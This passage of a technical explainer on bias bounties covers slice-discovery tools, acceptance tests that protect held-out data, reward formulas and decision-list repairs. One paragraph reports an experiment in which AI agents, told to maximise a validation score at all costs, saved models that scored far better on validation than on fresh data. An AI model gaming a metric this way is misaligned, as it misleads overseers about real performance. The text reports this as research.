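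Suppose the two models disagree about 120 of 1,000 people, and the proposed model is right about 80 of them. Using it for everyone would prevent 80 mistakes and cause 40, so μΔ would be 0.04. If the new group includes 70 of the 80 and only 10 of the other 40, μΔ rises to 0.06. The program then retrains the proposed model on this group and continues until a round raises μΔ by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it stops within 200 rounds.

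This method can get stuck at a pair that changing both the group and the model would improve, but changing either alone would not. For instance, a search that starts with retired people may stop at a small improvement for them and never find a larger one among students. Participants can reduce this risk by starting from several groups, such as the most promising ones from a column scan.

### Groups of images and text

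Image models often fail on particular kinds of picture, but scanning columns won't reveal which kinds, because pixel data has no column for snow or wheelchairs. *LADDER* (2024) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays and has a higher error rate for patients without a chest tube. Chest tubes treat the condition, so a model that relies on them to detect it will tend to miss people who still need treatment.

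Researchers call groups like this error slices and have written many programs to find them. A common one is Domino, from 2022. It uses a model such as CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. It then clusters the images by both their appearance and the tested model's predictions. A person or a language model can describe what the images in a cluster with many mistakes have in common.

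In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of Domino to examine a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The original Domino also uses the true labels to form clusters, but in a bounty the rule g has to identify a group's members from the input alone. The simplified version omits the labels, so it can assign a new X-ray to a group without the diagnosis. A participant could submit this assignment rule as g even without being able to describe the group.

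The program sorted 22,281 test images into 15 groups, on which the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Across groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age and the direction of the X-ray, it ranged from 80% to 94%. For 11 of the 15 groups, the difference in accuracy between the group and the remaining images was statistically significant.

Describing the groups was harder. The researchers compared each one with the dataset's unusually detailed records, but their descriptions of seven of the 15 still include the word "unknown". The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices generally explained more than patients' demographics did. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), a forerunner of the study, also found X-ray groups that did not match sex, age or ethnicity well. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may remain "clinically opaque".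 A participant looking for people whom a model serves badly may therefore find instead that it performs poorly on X-rays taken from a particular angle. That is worth fixing, but an organiser might not regard it as bias.

In one of the most worrying groups, which contains many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Its accuracy on this group was still 89%, slightly above the 87% for the whole test set. Few members of the group have the condition, so missing nearly all the cases hardly affects accuracy. Participants should check false negatives and false positives separately, even if the bounty pays only for reducing total mistakes.

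The study offers less evidence that the errors were avoidable. The researchers retrained the model to improve its accuracy on one group where it had performed poorly, which included many patients with pacemakers. On the 200 images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on people with and without the condition, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

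### How often people describe the groups correctly

A participant needs a correct description of a group to collect more examples of it or explain it to an organiser. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could write such descriptions. They gave 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs, many of which showed an object that a model had failed to detect. The students described where they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

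The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description, where they could find at least 15. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. This was true of 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 49% of those based on slices from another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% of those based on a random selection of the model's mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

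Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices that the two programs produced. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were about as likely to be correct (60%) as all descriptions of the two programs' slices (61%). The programs select pictures with many mistakes, so a slice might be full of undetected trains at night even though the model detects most other trains at night. Participants therefore need to test a description on new pictures, even if it fits the slice well.

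This was a small experiment, but more recent work had similar results. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) examined three methods and found that the model did perform much worse on the slices they identified, but that the methods' descriptions of those slices were not enough to act on.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured success differently, using four image datasets with groups already known to cause errors, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the slice that matched it best and measured what share of the slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. On ordinary image models, Domino scored between 44% and 75%. Clustering images by appearance, without using the model's mistakes, scored at most 20%.

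A slice's ten most typical images can misrepresent the rest of it. On the bird photographs, 53% of Domino's top ten images belonged to the known group, compared with only 5% of the whole slice. The scores may also overstate how well every method works, because each known group counts only the slice that fits it best. A program that produced two good slices and 18 meaningless ones would not score any lower for the meaningless ones, but a participant would have to spend time investigating all 20.

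Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100% on the top ten images, and between 66% and 95% on whole slices. It works only with a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then uses them to predict the label. The method clusters the model's mistakes by concept, so its descriptions come from the model's calculations. But somebody has to label the concepts in the training images, and a participant can't use the method on an ordinary model without first building a substitute that predicts concepts.

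### Language models that suggest groups

Another approach is to turn the images into a table. In *HiBug2*, a GPT model compares pairs of images and suggests attributes that differ between them, such as the object's colour, background clutter or image sharpness. It then records a value for each attribute in every image, so the program can search combinations of values as it would in any other table. Each group comes with a description because it is a combination of named values. For example, one classifier had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears when the teddy bears weren't holding anything.

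The main difficulty is the number of groups. For three models that classified pictures of bears, Chen and colleagues found 1,086, 499 and 384 combinations of three attributes on which accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's average. Many of these probably overlap, and some may be due to chance, since a group needed only ten images. A classifier that is right 78% of the time would fall that far below its average on about one in 20 random sets of ten images.

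Better evidence comes from groups that the program predicted in advance. Chen and colleagues had it suggest combinations it had not yet examined that might cause errors, then tested the models on them. Performance was lower in every task, by between 7.6% and 64.6% on average. They also trained one classifier on extra pictures from the worst groups, which raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. The same number of randomly chosen pictures raised it to 81.7%, so targeting the groups accounts for a bit over a third of the gain.

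In Konforti and colleagues' comparison, *HiBug2* scored between 25% and 60% on the top ten images for ordinary models, better than Domino on one dataset and worse on three. They were testing a rival method, but the result is a reason not to assume that readable descriptions are accurate. Language models can also produce badly wrong explanations. When Konforti and colleagues used Domino to explain a set of mistakes on women's faces, one of its keywords was "man".

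Comparing several models can help a participant judge which errors are avoidable. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of groups for each of four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average, and attributed this to the difficulty of the task. The overlap for the three bear classifiers was only 31%. When one public model does well on a group where another fails, the participant may be able to use the better model as h.

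*GH-ESD* (2025) extends this approach to object detection, where failures can depend on how things in a picture relate to each other. A language model generates possible explanations for the failures, a second model for images and text finds matching objects, and a statistical test checks whether errors follow the proposed pattern.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) used an annotator's judgements to find groups of toxic comments that a classifier handled badly, such as comments about a particular demographic. The annotator marked whether selected comments belonged to a group, and the program focused on comments for which its own predictions were least certain. For several groups, it achieved competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available membership labels. This method suits a participant who can recognise a problem on sight but doesn't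 have time to label thousands of examples.

An organiser could offer similar help. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest an interface where people select examples that the model gets wrong and software tries to learn a rule g that identifies others like them. A second program could then train h on the group. This would let people who can't train a model take part, though they would still need enough labelled examples for the software to learn from.

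### A prize for search tools

The US National Institutes of Health has rewarded people for building tools of this kind. Its National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences announced the *Bias Detection Tools in Health Care Challenge* in September 2022 and accepted entries until March 2023. Teams had to design a tool that could detect and correct bias in algorithms that help clinicians make decisions. The challenge covered both inaccurate predictions and "social bias", meaning unequal care that leads to worse health for some populations. After a technical evaluation, federal judges chose one first-place, two second-place and two third-place teams.

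William La Cava and Elle Lett won with InterFair, which used Fairness Oriented Multiobjective Optimization (FOMO). Multiobjective optimisation searches for a range of models that balance several goals differently, and rejects a model only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose one model has an error of 16% overall and 30% on its worst-served group, while another has 17% and 22%. The method would keep both, and the hospital would choose between them. In a bias bounty, a participant could instead submit the second model for the worst-served group alone, and the hospital could keep using the first for everyone else.

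A tool can be useful for many models, whereas a bounty finding applies to one. But for patients to learn whether their own hospital's model performs poorly for them, somebody still has to run the prize-winning tool on that model and publish the result. They may have to do so repeatedly, because changes in data and in users' behaviour can make a good model inaccurate over time, as NCATS also pointed out.

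## Checking submissions and setting the reward

After a participant submits a group and a model for it, the organiser must decide whether the improvement is real and how much to pay for it. The organiser bases both decisions on the held-out data, which become less reliable the more often they are used.

### How worthless submissions come to look good

Suppose that a group has 100 members in the held-out data, and that the current model and the proposed one are each wrong about 20% of the group, independently of each other. The proposed model is no improvement. But for any one member, there is a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance that it is right where the current model is wrong, and the same chance of the reverse. Score each correction as +1, each new mistake as −1 and everything else as 0. The measured improvement is the average of these 100 scores. Its expected value is zero, and its standard deviation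 is

√((0.16 + 0.16) / 100) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points.

A single worthless submission will usually appear to change its group's error by no more than about 11 points. Suppose participants send in 1,000 of them, each for a separate group of 100 people. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the best of the 1,000 will therefore appear to reduce its group's error by about 18 points (3.24 × 5.7), say from 29% to 11%, although the true error is 20% under both models.

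If all 1,000 submissions were for the same group, the organiser would compare them with the same set of mistakes by the current model. Only the proposed models' scores would vary by chance from one submission to the next, and the best would appear about 12 points better.

An organiser that expected 1,000 unrelated submissions could allow for some passing by chance by demanding a larger improvement. It is harder to allow for participants who use their results to choose what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that scores yes-or-no answers against 4,000 hidden labels. In its simplest form, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that match more than half of the labels, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept set is only slightly better than chance on those labels, but the vote combines these small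 advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the vote would match about 61% of the 4,000 labels, but still only half of any others.

Participants in a bias bounty can do this without meaning to cheat. Someone who repeatedly adjusts and resubmits a rule, keeping the changes that raise the score, is doing much the same thing less efficiently.

### The acceptance test

Globus-Harris and colleagues protect the held-out data by setting a high bar and telling participants almost nothing. Before the bounty starts, the organiser chooses the acceptance threshold ε and the maximum number of submissions U. For each pair (g, h), its software then takes these steps:

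1. It finds μ, the group's share of the held-out examples.
2. It subtracts h's error on the group from the current model's error to get Δ.
3. It accepts the submission if μΔ is at least 3ε/4 and rejects it otherwise.
4. It tells participants only whether it accepted or rejected the submission.
5. It stops after 2/ε acceptances or U submissions.

With ε set at 0.02, a submission needs a μΔ of at least 0.015. On 10,000 held-out examples, h must correct at least 150 more mistakes than it introduces. A model that reduces the error rate on a tenth of the population from 30% to 14% passes, since its μΔ is 0.016. One that reduces it to 16% has a μΔ of 0.014 and fails, and the participant doesn't learn how close it came.

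Theorem 11 in the paper states what the organiser gets in return. Let n be the number of held-out examples, drawn at random from the population, and let δ be the probability of failure that the organiser is willing to tolerate. Suppose that

n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where ln is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following are true of all the submissions at once:

- every accepted submission has a true μΔ of at least ε/2;
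- every rejected submission has a true μΔ of less than ε.

The true μΔ is the value in the whole population, which the organiser can only estimate. The threshold of 3ε/4 is halfway between ε/2 and ε, so the guarantee holds as long as no estimate is off by more than ε/4. A submission whose true μΔ is between ε/2 and ε may be accepted or rejected.

The theorem holds however participants choose their submissions and however complicated their models are, even if participants collude or try to fool the test.

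### Why so little feedback protects the data

Suppose the participants decide in advance how they will respond to every possible result. Their first submission can't depend on the held-out data, because the participants have learned nothing about those data yet. Their second is one of two pairs, depending on whether the organiser accepted the first, and their third is one of four. Someone could therefore, in principle, list every possible submission before anyone looked at the held-out data. If the data give a good estimate for everything on this list, they give a good estimate for whatever the participants actually submit.

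The organiser therefore needs enough data for the whole list, and the amount grows with the logarithm of the list's length, or roughly with the number of digits in that length. If any sequence of "accept" and "reject" were possible, 10,000 answers would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ histories, a number with 3,011 digits. But at ε = 0.02 the test stops after 100 acceptances, so nearly all the answers must be rejections, which leaves at most 10,000¹⁰⁰ histories, a number with 401 digits. If the organiser reported every score to four decimal places, the number of histories would have about 40,000 digits.

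Stopping after 2/ε acceptances shouldn't cut off any genuine findings. Each accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least ε/2 once the organiser adopts it, and the error can't fall below zero, so there can't be more than 2/ε acceptances as long as the guarantee holds.

Some competitions compromise by showing a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the previous best by some margin, as the leaderboard in *The Ladder* does. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on this kind of leaderboard that tries features one at a time and keeps each one that improves the displayed score. In a test on shuffled labels, which no feature could predict, the attack kept ten features that matched the labels by chance.

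Hiding the scores is not enough, because the attacker would also have learned which features to keep just from seeing which submissions were accepted. The acceptance threshold must be high enough, given the amount of data, that submissions rarely reach it by chance.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that someone can also defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission. This doesn't work against the test of Globus-Harris and colleagues, because U counts everyone's submissions together.

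The secrecy makes things harder for honest participants, who can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea. Some evidence suggests that this hurts their results less than one might expect. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including predicting income from census data. Some agents received numerical scores, while others learned only whether each model beat their best so far. On fresh data, the agents with less feedback did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. But people, unlike software, may be discouraged by such limited feedback, and they would learn even less in a bias bounty, where small improvements are also rejected.

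The same study also included a test without any protection. Agents could read the validation examples, which served as the held-out data, and were told to maximise the score at all costs. They saved 102 successive best models, 38 of which scored over 10% better on the validation examples than on fresh data.

### How much held-out data the organiser needs

Suppose the organiser wants to handle 10,000 submissions with ε = 0.02 and a 5% chance of failure. Then 2U/δ is 400,000, whose natural logarithm is 12.9, and

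n ≥ 65 × 12.9 / 0.02³ ≈ 105 million.

That is equal to almost a third of the US population, and the organiser would need the right answer for each person. The table shows how the requirement changes with the threshold and the number of submissions.

| ε | 10,000 submissions | 1 billion submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 31 million | 59 million |
| 0.02 | 105 million | 198 million |
| 0.01 | 838 million | 1.6 billion |

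Increasing the number of submissions from ten thousand to a billion less than doubles the required size of the holdout dataset, but halving the threshold multiplies it by eight. Globus-Harris and colleagues are right that the number of submissions hardly matters, which is useful when participants can automate their search. They also say that "a relatively small holdout dataset" can support an extremely long-running bounty, but any threshold low enough to be interesting requires an enormous dataset even with few submissions.

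*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) recommends daily limits on submissions, after a student competition in which one team's brute-force search produced almost half of them. Limits save computing time, but the theorem gives less reason to use them to protect the data, because cutting submissions from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the amount of data required by only 18%.

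### Ways to manage with less

The bound is larger than necessary partly because the proof rounds up to get a simple formula. Without the rounding, the same steps give about 75 million examples. The organiser can also lower the requirement by using the starting model's overall error. If that error is 0.20 and each acceptance reduces it by at least ε/2 = 0.01, there can't be more than 20 acceptances. Stopping after 20 instead of 100 shortens the list of possible histories and reduces the requirement to about 16 million examples.

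Another method is to add a little random noise to each comparison, so that the answers reveal less about particular people in the data. Globus-Harris and colleagues say this could reduce the amount of data needed by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 7 when ε is 0.02. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a reduction of the same size for leaderboards. The error of a randomised leaderboard shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4, compared with 1/n^(1/3) for the earlier version, so the amount of data needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε^2.5 instead of 1/ε^3.

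The organiser could also give feedback less often. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best method depends largely on the number of rounds in which people learn something and respond to it. Adding noise suits many rounds, but when there are only a few, splitting the data and using a new part for each round can work better.

For example, an organiser could collect 2,500 submissions a week for four weeks, test each week's batch on its own quarter of the data, and announce the results on Sunday. Nobody could tailor a submission to earlier results on the same data, so the organiser would have to allow only for the number of submissions, not for every possible history of results. Each quarter of the data would need about a million examples.

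| Procedure, for 10,000 submissions at ε = 0.02 | Held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Theorem 11 as stated | 105 million |
| Same proof without the rounding | 75 million |
| Same proof, stopping after 20 acceptances | 16 million |
| Theorem 11 with added noise, if the saving is exactly √(1/ε) | 15 million |
| Four weekly batches | 4 million |

With weekly batches, several teams may submit the same fix, because the organiser compares every submission in a batch with the same current model. If two accepted groups overlap, the organiser must also check with new data whether the second fix still helps after the first.

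All these figures protect against the worst possible participants, and real ones seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants repeatedly test models on the same data and the organiser ranks them at the end on data used only once. Bertran and colleagues report that the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

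Bertran and colleagues' own guarantee counts only the submissions that improved the best score. For five classification tasks with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, it gave margins of error between about 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The actual gaps between error on validation data and error on fresh data were at most 1.9 points. But their agents made no more than 50 submissions, and the margins apply to the error over everyone. A group of one person in a thousand can change that error by at most 0.1 points, so even the smallest of these margins is too wide to confirm an improvement for that group.

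An organiser with tens of thousands of examples can reasonably run a bounty without the full guarantee if it keeps a separate set to check the accepted submissions once at the end. It still has to pick a threshold. In reruns of the competition in *Diversified Ensembling*, a higher threshold than the original led to a worse final model, and a lower one led to overfitting. The paper suggests trying several values with trusted users first.

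### Why small groups fail the test

A group's error can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so μΔ can't exceed μ. At ε = 0.02, where the threshold is 0.015, no group under 1.5% of the population can pass, even if the current model is wrong about every member and the proposed model is right about all of them. Groups must be much larger to pass with more realistic improvements.

| Fall in the group's error | Smallest group that can pass |
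|---|---|
| 100 points | 1.5% of the population |
| 50 points | 3% |
| 20 points | 7.5% |
| 10 points | 15% |

Participants can partly get round this by combining groups. For example, one rule could pick out ten unrelated groups of 0.3% each. If h reduced the error by 50 percentage points in all of them, μΔ would be 0.015 and the submission would pass. But someone who knows about one group would need to find nine others, and a combined submission could pass even if h made one of its ten groups worse.

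Lowering the threshold to accept improvements on small groups is impractical under Theorem 11. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population, the current model is wrong on half of it, and h removes all of this error. The submission's μΔ is then 0.0005. To accept it, the organiser would have to set ε at about 0.00067, which under the theorem's formula would require 2.8 trillion held-out examples, hundreds of times the number of people alive.

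A better statistical test can do much more with the same data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change on the same benchmark. It also reveals only which changes it accepts. But it ignores everyone for whom the two models are both right or both wrong, and counts how often the new model wins among the rest. It then calculates the probability of getting at least that many wins if a fair coin decided each case. The more possible histories there are, the smaller this probability must be for the change to be accepted.

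This suits small groups because h replaces the current model only for the group's members, so the two models give the same answers for nearly everyone. According to Sun and colleagues, the smallest improvement in overall accuracy that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2dL / n)

where d is the share of people for whom exactly one of the models is right, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of histories. Theorem 11 takes no account of d and allows for the possibility that the models differ on everyone.

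For the 10,000th submission after 20 acceptances, with a 5% chance of any error over the whole bounty, L is about 170, so the probability of getting the observed number of wins by luck must be below about 1 in 10⁷⁴. If the new model wins every time, 246 wins are enough. In the example, the corrected mistakes make up 0.05% of the population, so a sample would need about 490,000 people to contain 246 of them. If a quarter of the changed predictions were wrong, the sample would need about 2.6 million people.

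Half a million examples is still a lot, but a large company or a census bureau could have that many. In exchange, the organiser gets a weaker guarantee, because an accepted change is an improvement but may be tiny.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a forest-cover dataset, with a language model proposing up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 held-out examples, keeping the best-scoring change led to 75 useless or harmful changes being accepted in 30 runs, almost a fifth of all accepted changes. Their test accepted none and produced a final model that was nearly as accurate. A simpler correction, which divided the allowed error equally among all the planned comparisons, also made no false acceptances but achieved only a third of the improvement. The experiment measured accuracy over the whole dataset, so it supports the method in general but provides little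 evidence of how the method performs on small groups.

### Paying in proportion to μΔ

Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying for each accepted submission in proportion to μΔ, the amount by which it lowers the overall error. *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2011) had proposed a similar scheme, in which participants bet on updates to a shared model and their profit depends on how much the update improves the model's performance on test data. Having to bet discourages people from submitting worthless updates.

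Payment in proportion to μΔ has a limit that the organiser can calculate in advance. If the organiser pays R dollars per unit of overall error and adopts each accepted fix before testing the next one, the payments add up to

R × (μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂ + …) = R × (starting error − final error)

which can't be more than R times the starting error. At $100,000 per unit and a starting error of 0.20, the organiser pays at most $20,000, however many people take part. It will probably pay less, because some error is unavoidable. If even the Bayes optimal model has an error of 0.15, the most it can owe is $5,000.

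The formula is also hard to exploit. Splitting a group into ten parts and submitting them separately earns the same total as submitting it whole, and adding people whose predictions don't change earns nothing extra.

However, a payment that depends on the measured μΔ reveals that value to the participant, which the acceptance test avoids doing. If the organiser rounded each payment to one of 100 possible amounts, it would need about 50% more data to keep the guarantee at ε = 0.02. It would be simpler to announce acceptances during the bounty and calculate all the payments after it closes.

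Early participants also have an advantage because they can submit the easiest improvements. *Diversified Ensembling* suggests rewards that grow with time or with the number of fixes already accepted. This would keep people working but also encourage them to withhold findings until the rate rises. The risk that someone else will submit a finding first limits how long they can wait, though less so for a group that few others are studying. The organiser should calculate its maximum bill from the highest rate it might pay.

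The most serious objection is that the formula pays for accuracy, not fairness. Eliminating a 50% error rate in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population earns $50. A participant who submits everyone as the group, with a model that lowers the overall error from 20% to 17%, earns $3,000, or 60 times as much. Twitter's multiplier rose much less steeply with the number of people affected. Under the acceptance test at ε = 0.02, the small-group fix wouldn't earn even $50, because the smallest finding that can pass is worth $1,500.

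The organiser can reduce the problem by training the best general model it can before the bounty opens. Participants then have less opportunity to earn money easily from improvements that have nothing to do with any particular group, but the ratio between large groups and small ones stays the same.

### Paying more for small groups

An organiser could pay for the fall in the group's error, Δ, without multiplying by the group's weight. At $1,000 per unit of Δ, the fix for the group that makes up 0.1% of the population would earn $500, as much as the same improvement for half the population. This treats the groups equally, but it encourages participants to define groups more narrowly. Suppose a new model corrects 40 mistakes in a group of 200 people and changes nothing else. Δ is then 0.2, which earns $200. If a rule can pick out just those 40 people, Δ becomes 1 and the payment rises to $1,000,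 although the model corrects the same 40 mistakes.

Any formula that pays more per corrected mistake in small groups lets participants earn more by presenting one large group as several small ones. A minimum group weight limits the extra payout. If every group must contain at least 0.1% of the population, the values of Δ can add up to at most the starting error divided by 0.001, which is 200 when the starting error is 0.20. At $1,000 per unit, the organiser would pay at most $200,000, ten times the limit under payment by μΔ.

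A separate prize fund for small groups is easier to control. The organiser could set aside $5,000 for groups under 1% and divide it in proportion to μΔ among the findings that pass a suitable test. This fixes the total payout, and splitting a small group earns nothing extra. Participants could still cut a large group into slices that qualify. To discourage this, the organiser could add together slices that use the same model and pay the ordinary rate if their combined weight exceeds 1%. Participants could disguise the slices by training slightly different models, so somebody would have to check the winning entries before paying.

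Neither method helps if the held-out data contain too few members of the group to test a finding. The organiser could instead collect more data on that group. If two models each have an error of about 20% and make their mistakes independently, 500 members are enough to measure the difference between them to within about 5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Finding 500 members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population by random sampling would mean labelling data on about half a million people.

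The participant must finalise g and h before the organiser collects the new sample. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the same safeguard for AI systems that propose changes to themselves, and warns that its simple guarantee does not allow unrestricted reuse of the sample. Each test therefore needs new people, which is too expensive for 10,000 submissions but feasible for a shortlist of five or ten.

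The organiser also has to be able to find people in the group, which favours groups that somebody can describe. It can recruit women over 65 who work part-time, but it can't recruit the people selected by a long formula unless it first collects all the features in that formula.

Participants could abuse this by nominating group after group at the organiser's expense. The organiser can ask for evidence from the training data first, or charge a deposit that it returns if the finding holds up, although a deposit would deter poorer participants. It shouldn't let participants choose the people in the new sample, because they could pick those for whom h happens to work. If only a community group can reach the people concerned, the organiser could ask it for a list of willing members and sample from that list at random.

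## Adding accepted fixes to the model

An accepted submission contains everything needed to update the model, so the organiser doesn't have to retrain anything. Globus-Harris and colleagues use the submitted model h for people in the submitted group g and the old model for everyone else.

After a fix is added, participants try to improve on the updated model. Each new fix goes in front of the earlier ones, forming a decision list. The software checks whether a person belongs to the newest fix's group, then the next newest, and so on. It uses the predictor paired with the first group that matches, or the starting model if none does.

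### Why the process must end

A fix doesn't change the predictions for people outside g, so their error stays the same. The error of g's members, who make up a share μ of the population, falls by Δ, so the overall error falls by μΔ (Theorem 9 in the paper).

Theorem 10 limits the number of fixes. If each fix has a μΔ of at least ε, T fixes lower the overall error by at least Tε. The error can't fall below zero, so T can't exceed the starting error divided by ε. With a starting error of 0.30 and an ε of 0.01, there can be at most 30 fixes. If even the Bayes optimal model has an error of 0.20, there can be at most 10. The acceptance test may let through fixes with a μΔ of only ε/2, which doubles these limits.

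### Two groups that overlap

Theorem 9 covers the overall error and the error on the group being fixed, but not the error on groups that earlier participants fixed. Suppose groups A and B each contain 200 of 1,000 people, with 100 people in both. The starting model is wrong about 30% of the people in every part of the population. The table shows the number of mistakes at each stage.

| | Only in A (100) | In both (100) | Only in B (100) | In neither (700) | Total | A's error | B's error |
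|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 210 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| After fix A | 15 | 5 | 30 | 210 | 260 | 10% | 17.5% |
| After fix B | 15 | 20 | 5 | 210 | 250 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| After the repair | 15 | 5 | 5 | 210 | 235 | 10% | 5% |

Fix B lowers both B's error and the overall error. But its predictor now comes first in the list, so it applies to the 100 people in both groups, for whom it is worse than A's. A's error rises from 10% to 17.5%, which undoes more than a third of A's earlier improvement. An organiser who checked only the overall error and B's error would not notice this rise.

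The repair sends members of A back to the model as it was after fix A. This returns A's error to 10% and also lowers B's from 12.5% to 5%. Both groups improve because the repair changes predictions only for people who belong to both, so any reduction in A's mistakes is also a reduction in B's. A third group's error could still rise if B's predictor was more accurate for that group's members in the overlap.

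### Repairs and pointers

After accepting a fix, the software looks for repairs automatically. It pairs every group already in the list with every earlier version of the model, and tests each pair as if a participant had submitted it. Here the successful pair is group A with the model after fix A, and its μΔ is 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015. If a repair harms another accepted group, the software tests the pairs again. The repairs eventually stop, because each one lowers the overall error and counts towards the limit on fixes.

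These extra tests also use the held-out data, and there can be up to 8/ε³ of them, or a million when ε is 0.02. For a bounty with 10,000 submissions, they raise the theoretical data requirement from 105 million examples to about 142 million.

Returning to the later version of the model can keep A's error lower than putting A's original predictor back at the front of the list, which might seem simpler. If a third fix, accepted between the other two, had reduced A's error from 10% to 8%, returning to the later version would keep it at 8%, whereas putting the original predictor first would raise it back to 10%.

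Nor does the software need to copy the earlier version, since that version is still there as the tail of the list. The repair is a pointer to it:

1. If the person is in A, go to entry 3.
2. If the person is in B, use B's predictor.
3. If the person is in A, use A's predictor.
4. Otherwise, use the starting model.

Someone in both groups goes from entry 1 to entry 3 and gets A's predictor. Someone only in B gets B's.

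Theorem 14 gives the resulting guarantee. With high probability, the current model f satisfies the following for every group g already in the list:

L(f, g) ≤ (lowest error of any earlier version on g) + ε / μ(g)

The last term is a serious weakness for small groups. With ε at 0.01, it allows error to rise by 5 percentage points in a group the size of A and by 50 points in a group with a weight of 0.02. A fix for the smaller group must lower its error by at least 37.5 points on the held-out data to be accepted, but a later fix could then raise that error by 37 points without triggering a repair. The organiser could use a more sensitive test for repairs, such as the one Sun and colleagues proposed.

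### Groups that nobody has submitted

The guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the list. In the example, fix B reduces the mistakes among people only in B from 30 to 5. Suppose all 5 remaining mistakes are among ten wheelchair users, and the starting model was right about all ten. Their error rate has risen from 0% to 50%, but the software won't look for a repair because nobody has submitted them as a group.

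A participant who noticed could submit them with the starting model as h, without training anything. But μΔ would be only 0.005, too small to pass when ε is 0.01.

The organiser can protect some groups from the beginning by adding them to the list of groups the software checks, with the starting model as their first predictor. This doesn't change any predictions, and for a few dozen groups it requires little extra data. Doing this for every recorded race, sex and age band would make sense. However, it can't help groups that nobody thought of, and finding those is the main reason for holding a bias bounty.

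### The experiments on four states

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the procedure on US census data from 2018. They predicted employment in New York, income in Oregon, health insurance coverage in Texas and travel time in Florida. Each dataset had between 21,918 and 196,966 people. The starting model was a deliberately crude decision tree with only one split.

They then introduced the 11 demographic groups from their test on 13 states, each with its own decision tree, at most ten levels deep. They used the held-out fifth of each dataset to decide whether to accept each tree and whether earlier groups needed repairs.

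After a group entered the list, its error on the held-out data never increased. This shows that the software worked as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the guarantee holds for new people, because the software used those same data to choose fixes and repairs.

Most groups' errors also fell before the researchers introduced those groups. With such a crude starting model, a tree trained for one group will often help others. The exception was the Native group in Oregon, which included Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Its error rose significantly when the researchers added trees for young and middle-aged people. Only about 110 members of the group would have been in the test data, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the guarantee doesn't prevent this kind of harm.

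Repairs were "rather common", and in the New York list they did more than restore old fixes. Some repairs for Black and Native people pointed to the version of the model created when the tree for old people was added. That version was more accurate for each group than the tree trained on that group alone. Repairs for young people, by contrast, always pointed to the tree trained on them.

The researchers ran the New York experiment twice, introducing the groups in a different order each time. The software accepted the trees for men and women in the first run. In the second, it rejected them and instead accepted trees for Asian, white, multiracial and middle-aged people. The paper describes the final errors as quite similar. The overall errors differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the errors for Black people differed by 6.5 points, or about 1,560 people in the full dataset.

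These figures can't all be right. Men and women together make up the whole dataset, and their errors reportedly differed by 1.6 and 0.8 points, so the overall errors must have differed by at least 0.3 points. If the figures for the groups are roughly correct, the order still affected the error on some groups much more than the overall error. In a bounty, the order depends on who happens to submit first. The organiser could reduce this effect by retesting rejected submissions on the final model.

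### Methods for groups chosen in advance

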